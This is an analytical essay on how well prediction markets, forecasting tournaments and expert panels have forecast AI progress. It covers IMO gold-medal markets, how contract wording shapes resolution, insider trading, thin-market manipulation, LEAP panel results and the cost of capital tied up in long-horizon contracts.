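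Other contracts concern AI companies. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the company's value when it goes public into seven ranges. It closes at the end of 2027 and had drawn $319,365 in trades. At one point, a Yes share in the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion cost 21 cents and a No share cost 85 cents. At those prices, traders can expect to profit from buying Yes only if they put the probability above 21%, and from buying No only if they put it below 15%. Traders with estimates in between cannot expect to profit from either, so a pricing error of a few points can last. Buying Yes in all seven ranges would have cost more than $1.11 to receive a guaranteed $1.

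Prices in markets about companies also respond to many things besides technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* follows a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026. After the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the price fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, though nothing about the company's models had changed.

The large calibration studies by Le and by Dickerson and colleagues give no separate figure for AI contracts, and Asterisk measured accuracy for all its useful markets together. The best available evidence on traded AI questions therefore comes from individual cases.

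### The price of a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that require written proofs. In February 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, published their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the IMO in or before 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Manifold ran a market on the question they disagreed about, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and its price jumped to 85% in early 2025.

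Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* covered only the 2025 contest. Stored copies of the page, ordered by number of traders, show the price falling from 69% with 142 traders to 51% with 206 and 44% with 294. In the comments, traders argued about the American olympiad held in March, where leading models had scored under 5%. A Gemini model released shortly afterwards scored about 25%, but some suspected that it had seen the problems. Just before the results, the price fell to about 26%, partly because nobody had heard of a company attempting the contest. In July, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard under the same time limits as the students.

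The price had therefore become less accurate as the contest approached. A forecast of 69% has a Brier score of 0.10 when the event happens, 44% has 0.31, and 26% has 0.55. This may reflect a bias against AI progress, and some of the evidence supports that reading. Epoch AI (2025) points out that Google had announced in May that a version of Gemini had solved a medium-hard problem from the American contest, so the news about ability was public while the price was falling.

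But part of the price concerned whether a company would enter, finish in time and publish the result, and the companies' silence was evidence about that. The outcome also says little about whether the price was biased. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that the 44% price was equally likely to be correct or to be biased, and that the correct probability was 80% if it was biased. After a Yes, the probability of bias would rise from 50% to about 65%. With the 26% price, it would rise to about 75%. Neither figure is close to proof, and a Yes would not have looked like an error against the 85% price of early 2025. People also remember this market because its result was surprising, so it is a poor sample of AI markets in general.

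### When the wording decides

Traders on other platforms were betting on almost the same event under different rules, and these rules mattered more than the mathematics.

| Market | What a Yes required | Size | Price or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Gold in 2025, as shown by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize | $1 million, 929 traders | Last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes |
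| Kalshi | Gold before 2026, as verified by the Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets | $88,019 | 30 cents in spring 2025 |
| Manifold | Gold by an AI that the public could use before the contest | 35 traders | Resolved No on 29 July |
| Manifold | Yudkowsky or Christiano accepts that an AI has succeeded | Single bets of 10,000 in play money | Resolved on 9 December |

Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows Yes shares in the first of these contracts ending almost worthless in the year that AI reached gold-medal standard. Traders who bought Yes because they correctly expected AI to reach that standard lost their stake. The contract's named sources were contests with their own conditions. In 2022, Yudkowsky had complained that a requirement to publish the AI's code beforehand could prevent a Yes even if the ability existed. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal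 this year?* had a similar rule. On Manifold, a commenter noticed that real-money markets stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. Much of this 40-point gap may therefore have come from differences in the markets' rules.

Contracts like these can also distort calibration studies. In a data set of resolved contracts, Polymarket's question counts as a technology event that did not happen, which would support the finding that prices on technology are too high. But anyone who reads Yes as "AI can do this" would say the price was too low.

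Polymarket used the same wording the next year for its contract on a 2026 gold medal, which traded at about 82 cents when Struct showed $6,000 in volume from 99 traders. *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) later gave 22%, with $10,000 traded. AI had not become worse at mathematics, so the price probably fell because traders had looked more closely at who would settle the question. Astral Codex Ten observes that with thousands of markets settling each month, some are bound to depend on odd cases that the people writing their rules didn't foresee.

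For general AI, a question's wording can instead make the resolution date earlier. A platform can't wait for everyone to agree that a machine is generally intelligent, so it lists tests that a system must pass. The question resolves when a system has passed them all, even if it still can't do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a list of benchmarks is likely to be completed long before anything that a layperson would call general AI exists. Lists that include robotics tasks should take longer.

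Forecasts of AI progress can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even for a single definition, changing how the question was asked moved the answer by 10 to 15 years. On Metaculus, forecasts for general AI under threshold definitions went from about 50 years away to about five. Better information about AI must explain much of that change, since forecasts under definitions that include robotics shortened too. But a reader who takes a Metaculus date for the year when machines can do all human work is applying a forecast to the wrong event, even if the forecast is correct, and averaging more forecasters does not fix that error.

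### Traders with inside knowledge

Some people already know the answers to questions about AI launches. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. According to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, and an analysis flagged 77 suspicious positions going back to March 2023. These patterns come from public trading records and don't identify anyone. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a way to detect leaks using such records, and its cases include several recent OpenAI launches.

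In the best-documented case, prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer used confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Department of Justice, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Google told the Associated Press that the employee had seen marketing material using a tool available to all employees (Fortune, 2026). If so, many other employees could have made the same trades.

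Insider trading makes a price more accurate just before an announcement. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that platforms have courted insiders for this reason. But this does not help with long-range questions, because nobody at any company knows in 2026 which models will exist in 2032. A market's good record on launch dates would therefore exaggerate how well it forecasts AI progress.

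Insiders may also drive away the traders who could correct a shared bias. Suppose an outsider believes a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. If there is a one-in-six chance that the seller knows the event will not happen, the contract is worth only 5/6 × 60, or 50 cents, and the outsider expects no profit. A careful person who is right about AI would then stay out, leaving the price where less careful traders had put it.

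### Interested parties in thin markets

In a market with few traders, one person who cares about the probability can set it. The Manifold market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had nine traders and stood at 12%. When a research team announced good results on the contest problems using a model that already existed, a trader objected that the team had added new software around the model and given it small hints. The objection may well have been correct, but the trader, who admitted "I am not a disinterested party", stood to gain if the market's creator accepted it.

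Changing the price directly can be cheap. Under Hanson's market scoring rule with the constant *b* at $100, raising a price from 12% to 30% costs about $23, and the expected loss is about $9 if 12% was right. In a large market other traders would quickly trade against the change and collect that money, but with nine traders it may take days for anyone to notice. An investor, a company or a campaigner who wants a figure to quote could afford it.

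When a market's outcome depends on another market's price, traders have an added reason to push that price up or down. Manifold's *Will the linked market average >= 40% in September 2025?* let people bet on another market's average price over a month. Its creator thought the other market's price was too high. To reduce the risk of manipulation, the creator closed betting before September began and used a long average, which would be expensive to distort.

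## The record on AI progress: tournaments, surveys and expert panels

In a thin market, one determined trader can set the price. Organisers of tournaments and surveys can prevent that, because they choose who takes part and nobody can buy extra influence. They can also recruit experts or people with good forecasting records, pay them for accuracy and have them debate. If people underestimate AI progress because they are careless or poorly informed, these measures should help.

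### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used all of these measures. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants first forecast alone and then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Many of the 172 questions concern distant events, including human extinction, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

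Four of the 38 questions were about what AI systems could do. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

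| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The strength of the evidence against the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But AI scores tend to rise together, so the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. This is good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but weaker evidence that the experts did.

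The experts may have done better on AI because they expected more from technology in general. They were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

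The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as expected if much of the individual error is noise. But the medians did no better than a simple formula that extended each existing trend. The institute suggests that such formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

The incentives and months of discussion did not remove the shared error about AI. They may have reduced it, but the results can't show by how much. Over the 38 questions, a sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, but they differed from the participants in skill as well as preparation, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of incentives and discussion.

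### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Most of the tournament's superforecasters were not AI specialists, and they may have started from too sceptical a view. For its survey of forecasts for 2025, AI Digest recruited nearly the opposite kind of group, with 421 respondents who came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

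Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About a third did, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
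| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

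On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was about 7 points too low on average. So the respondents do not seem to have been biased toward fast progress, even though they expected more progress than most people do. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

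Opposite errors cancelled out in the FrontierMath survey, which made its combined median forecast of 40% more accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. Forecasters then slightly overreacted, and the median afterwards was about 10% above the result.

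Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Their ranges for revenue contained the result only 58% of the time, compared with about 77% across all seven questions and an intended 80%.

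The median forecast of public concern about AI was three times too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public issue within the year. The respondents' own worries may have misled them, since a group selected for its interest in AI may overestimate how much other people will care about it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers posed by its models. Respondents put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. OpenAI sets the ratings itself and could raise one as a precaution, so these questions test forecasts of the company's decisions as well as its technology.

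### Help for novices in biology

The low forecast for the last of those ratings came mostly from misjudging biology. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they did not expect a model to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, which could also raise the rating. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have done this.

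Better-qualified forecasters had made a similar mistake. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models help people with biological tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published its work on this subject, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025.

The biology experts' knowledge may not have helped much, because forecasting this kind of assistance also requires knowing what the models can do. A biologist may know which steps a novice would find hard without knowing that a model can now explain them. Superforecasters would lack the biology and perhaps the experience with models too. If neither group had the relevant knowledge, averaging their forecasts would not supply it.

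### A standing panel of experts

The institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track such errors over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The participants were 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Every month or so, the institute sends out five or six questions with background data and detailed resolution rules. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, with extra prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

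Self-selection affects who joins the panel. The researchers listed 4,013 potential members, and 280 of them (about 7%) completed a survey. The panel also includes people whom invited experts recommended. People connected to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure, such as greater enthusiasm for AI among people who agreed to join.

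Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement. If each expert's forecast is a probability distribution, then

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means.

The two parts contributed 49% and 51%. Averaging the experts' means can reduce the second part to the extent that it is noise. But neither part includes errors that all the experts share, so the spread of a panel's forecasts can understate how uncertain a reader should be.

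Many readers misunderstood one of the panel's best-known figures. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it and that most would choose another scenario would answer 23%, despite thinking the rapid scenario had almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute has since changed the wording.

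### Early results from the panel

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

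That result looks less dramatic because the test was small. One reader noted that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The question also asked for the best score by any model, which is more likely to be high by luck than a single model's score. If ten models each had an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, at least one would solve five or more about 39% of the time.

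The miss in the FrontierMath forecast is harder to explain as bad luck. In mid-2025, when the best score on the benchmark's three easier tiers was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected 90% or more. OpenAI scored 98% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so AI has very probably passed 75% on the easier tiers, about four years before the median expert expected.

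In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about time horizons, the length of software task (in hours of expert human work) that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

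The experts' longer-range forecast seems to assume a sharp slowdown. A horizon that grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected this by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have extended the trend correctly for one year and then stopped compounding.

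These early results exaggerate how often the panel's forecasts are too low, because a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until the year ends. Contracts that resolve early can make a market look too pessimistic about AI in a similar way.

Panel members have also raised their expectations. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People who weigh evidence properly should not be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts, so repeated upward revisions are a sign of bias. A single revision is weak evidence of bias, because nine months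 of news can be surprising.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

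Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Experts who gave low probabilities argued that these problems need new concepts rather than skilled use of known techniques, or that current kinds of AI could not do such work. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

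On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, and a computer had checked the proof (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a second proof, made with heavy AI assistance, for the case with no outside force on the fluid (described in Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, appeared the same month and was also made with AI.

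The question has not resolved yet. It can resolve Yes only if the Clay institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so the earliest possible date is September 2028. If AI only helped with the solution, five specialists must also agree that its part was original, important and unlikely without AI. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster on the panel, had read these rules and explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

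| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | The two-year rule makes a Yes impossible |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | Depends on how quickly the Clay institute acts |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | A Yes is very likely |

The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 was too high, because by late 2025 the two-year rule had almost ruled out a Yes by 2027. The 2030 question could still resolve No. In the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the prize came more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay now would last until 2033.

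If the question resolves Yes by 2040, the 60% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. As with the Olympiad market, a single Yes would be weak evidence that 60% was too low. Someone who had thought 60% and 95% equally likely to be the right probability would, after a Yes, give 95% only a 61% chance of being right.

The early date is more informative. For the question to resolve Yes by 2030, someone had to publish a solution by the end of 2028. If the experts took this into account and thought a solution equally likely in each year, their 20% implies about a 7% chance of one in the first year. If they ignored the rule, their 10% for 2027 implies about 4%. A solution within about a year would raise the probability of a rival view that gave it a 30% chance from 50% to between 82% and 87%. That shift is substantial, but it comes from one event on a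 question that people now single out because the result was surprising. The Riemann proof adds less evidence than it seems to, since the same improvement in AI probably explains both results.

A median also limits what the best-informed experts can contribute. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, but they could not move the median by being more confident, whereas traders can move a price by betting heavily. Mayland had been surprised that others seemed to give the DeepMind statement so little weight. Company leaders are not reliable guides either. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's December 2024 prediction that AI would probably exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, when the best systems were still failing about a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks.

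The panel's forecast of government action shows a similar gap between an event and the wording of the question. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

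### Which way the errors point

Forecasts of what AI systems can do have mostly been too low, but forecasts of other things have missed in both directions.

| Forecasters | When they forecast | AI abilities | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Too low on all four questions | Climate technology too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Two close, two too low, one too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
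| LEAP experts | 2025–2026 | Too low on programming and mathematics so far | Mostly unresolved |

Results in the Metaculus tournament were similarly split, with benchmark scores higher than forecast, but computing power and paper counts lower. This may be because companies can improve a test score quickly by working on it directly, whereas building factories or changing public opinion takes longer. AI companies' revenue does not fit this explanation, since it depends on customers but grew much faster than people expected.

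Shorter horizons have not reliably produced smaller errors. AI Digest's one-year forecasts were mostly close, while some of the persuasion tournament's three-year forecasts were far off. But the one-year forecast for MATH in Jacob Steinhardt's contest was far too low, and AI performance on programming problems passed LEAP's forecast within weeks. The timing of surveys relative to new models may matter more. Many AI Digest respondents answered just after o3's results had shown how quickly scores could rise, while LEAP's experts answered just before GPT-5.2.

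Forecasters can also learn from their errors. In Steinhardt's contest, the first year's results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts, and Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in*. According to Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. This comparison is based on very few test scores.

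Skilled forecasters were more accurate than the public, by a wide margin in the persuasion tournament. On FrontierMath, the public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%, even further from what happened than the experts' 75%. The type of skilled forecaster has mattered less. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters expected much less AI progress than experts in 2022 and slightly less in 2025, but by spring 2026 they expected eight-hour time horizons sooner than the experts did.

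Superforecasters may have started low because, like Metaculus's bots, they lean toward the status quo. That habit usually makes their forecasts more accurate. In the persuasion tournament, individuals found it hard to beat a formula that predicted no change. People earn good records on geopolitical questions partly by expecting little to happen. Doing well on AI questions does not guarantee accuracy the next time either. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and a year later underestimated how fast time horizons would grow.

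The persuasion tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the answer is Yes, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both close to the worst possible. The logarithmic rule would separate the groups more clearly, with a loss of 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts.

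## Questions that pay late or never

A forecasting tournament can include questions that won't be settled until 2030 because its forecasters commit only their time. Traders in a prediction market have to put up money, and on many contracts that money earns nothing until the question resolves. The longer that takes, the larger a pricing error must be before anyone gains by correcting it.

### The cost of tied-up money

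Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens within ten years, the right probability is 2%, and a safe account earns 4% a year. A dollar in the account grows to 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48. A Yes share pays 2 cents on average, so it beats the account only if it costs less than 0.02/1.48, or about 1.4 cents. A No share pays 98 cents on average, so it beats the account only if it costs less than 0.98/1.48, or about 66 cents, which means a Yes price above about 34 cents.

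Traders who know that the true probability is 2% do best not to trade the contract at any price from 1.4% to 34%. A price of 20% would be ten times too high, but betting against it would earn only about 2% a year. If the contract settled in one year, that range would narrow to 1.9% to 5.8%.

Even very large errors can be unattractive to correct. In the earlier example of ten traders, nine believe 30% when the right probability is 60%. If the contract settles in ten years, an unbiased trader who buys at 30 cents doubles their money on average, or about 7% a year, with a 40% chance of losing the whole stake. American shares have returned roughly 10% a year over the past century, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

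Traders don't have to hold a contract until it resolves. A trader who buys No at 80 cents and sells it at 90 a year later earns 12.5%. But the price will move that far only if other traders change their minds within the year.

### Interest on positions

Some platforms now pay interest on open positions, which narrows the range. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 at 4.05% a year. It now pays a variable rate, most recently 3.50%, on cash and positions to eligible American customers with an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on its forecast contracts.

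The next table shows the effect on the 2% contract if the price stays the same for ten years and traders reinvest the interest elsewhere. It does not account for risk.

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | Buying Yes pays if Yes is below | Buying No pays if Yes is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 1.4% | 34% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | None | 0.8% | 62% |
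| 10% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 52% |

Interest nearly makes up for what a trader would have earned in a savings account, but it makes little difference to someone who would otherwise buy shares. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current value. In Maresca's example, a trader spends $500 on 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each, then earns interest on only $250 after the price drops to 25 cents.

Polymarket pays 4% only on a published list of 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none about AI. On its other markets, each pair of Yes and No shares locks up $1 of collateral, according to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*. Traders can recover that money before the market resolves only by selling their shares or handing in a matching pair.

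### How horizon affects real prices

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. No shares traded at around 96 cents for months, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026). The 4-cent discount more likely reflects the return traders wanted for leaving their money there for most of a year than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people placed $3.3 million on the contract.

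The buyers of Yes didn't have to believe that Christ would return. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, a blog post on the same market, compares it with a contract on whether Kamala Harris would win Kentucky in 2024. Her chance was about 0.1%, yet traders who bought Yes at 0.3% in late October could sell at 1.5% on election day. According to the post, Yes becomes more valuable when other traders want their cash back. Even if everybody knew an event was impossible, Yes would still trade above zero, at a price that depended on how much traders expected to want money later.

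Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this affects prices in general. A trader who values a dollar at settlement at 1/*β* of a dollar today buys Yes at price *m* only if their belief is above *βm*, and buys No only if it is below 1 − *β*(1 − *m*). With *β* at 1.1 and a price of 80%, buyers of Yes need a belief above 88%, while buyers of No need one below 78%. Traders with beliefs between those thresholds stay out, and that range extends eight points above the price but only two below it. Under most plausible spreads of opinion, Yes therefore loses more buyers than No does, and the price drifts down toward 50%. By the same reasoning, a price of 20% drifts up toward 50%.

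They tested this on 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange of the 2000s. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was larger when contracts had more than 100 days left. It was also larger in politics, where the two figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

Page and Clemen then tested whether a trader could have profited from the pattern. They identified it in the older half of the markets and applied a simple rule to the newer half, buying above 50% and selling below it. The rule earned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing. So the bias could last because few people found the profit worth the wait. A 25% rate is high, though, and a less crude rule would have earned more.

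Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet its long-term contracts stayed biased. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders give up more than bank interest when their money is tied up. A trader who makes 2% on each quick trade and reinvests the proceeds earns over 10% in five trades. Experts may therefore do little to correct prices on distant AI questions, because they have the best other uses for their money.

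The model implies that nobody should buy at a price above 1/*β*, but trades took place at nearly every price up to 99.9%. Page and Clemen suspect that some of the remaining traders enjoy gambling or want to influence the price other people see.

Le found a similar drift on today's platforms, but it is harder to interpret because Le did not separate the cost of waiting from other causes and left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a contract on an unlikely catastrophe would usually trade.

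Gebele and Matthes tried to separate forecasting error from the discount traders apply because they must wait to be paid. They treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount that grows with the time to settlement. To estimate the discount, they took Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, dropped those that later reversed sharply, and treated the highest prices at each horizon as the price of a contract almost certain to pay a dollar. Adjusting for this discount removed between 48% and 88% of the relationship between horizon and apparent error. Much of the apparent error in forecasts of near-certain events is therefore probably compensation for waiting.

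The true share may be lower. Excluding the contracts that reversed makes the rest look safer in hindsight than they did to traders, so some of the estimated discount may reflect real doubt, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. Their formula also can't hold for both sides of a contract at once. Yes and No together cost $1, so a discount on a near-certain No share becomes a premium on Yes. A contract on an AI disaster within the year could easily trade at 4% even if the probability is close to zero.

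Contract design also affects the discount. On some Polymarket events with several outcomes, traders can convert No shares in some outcomes into Yes shares in the others plus cash. With three outcomes, No on A and No on B together pay the same as $1 plus a Yes on C, so a trader who holds both can get that dollar back immediately. Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts in these markets. A set of contracts on the year of an AI milestone would therefore have smaller discounts if the platform allowed this conversion.

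Maresca simulated a market on an event whose true probability was set at either 5% or 95%. Ten copies of the AI model GPT-5.2 each saw 200 random draws that gave evidence about that probability, then traded for ten rounds. The event was either four days or two years away, and positions either paid interest or didn't.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
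|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The long horizon added 0.7 points of error, far less than the 6 points that Maresca's extension of an earlier economic model predicted, and interest removed about 83% of the added error. But these traders had good evidence and no shared bias, so the price could be accurate even with little money in the market. For AI questions, where a few accurate traders may have to outbid the rest, the fall in traders' investment from 75% to 17% of their wealth may matter more than the added error.

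### Contracts on extinction

A long horizon delays the winner's payment, but a correct bet on human extinction never pays. A Yes share that pays $1 if AI kills everyone before 2036 is worth nothing to anyone who holds it to the end, whether they think the probability is 1% or 90%, because they will either lose their stake or be dead.

A No share, by contrast, pays $1 in every future in which anyone can spend money. A trader compares buying it with putting the same sum in a savings account, which is also useful only if people survive. The probability of survival multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. An optimist and a pessimist who earn the same interest on savings will therefore pay the same for No, so the price cannot show what either believes or which of them is right.

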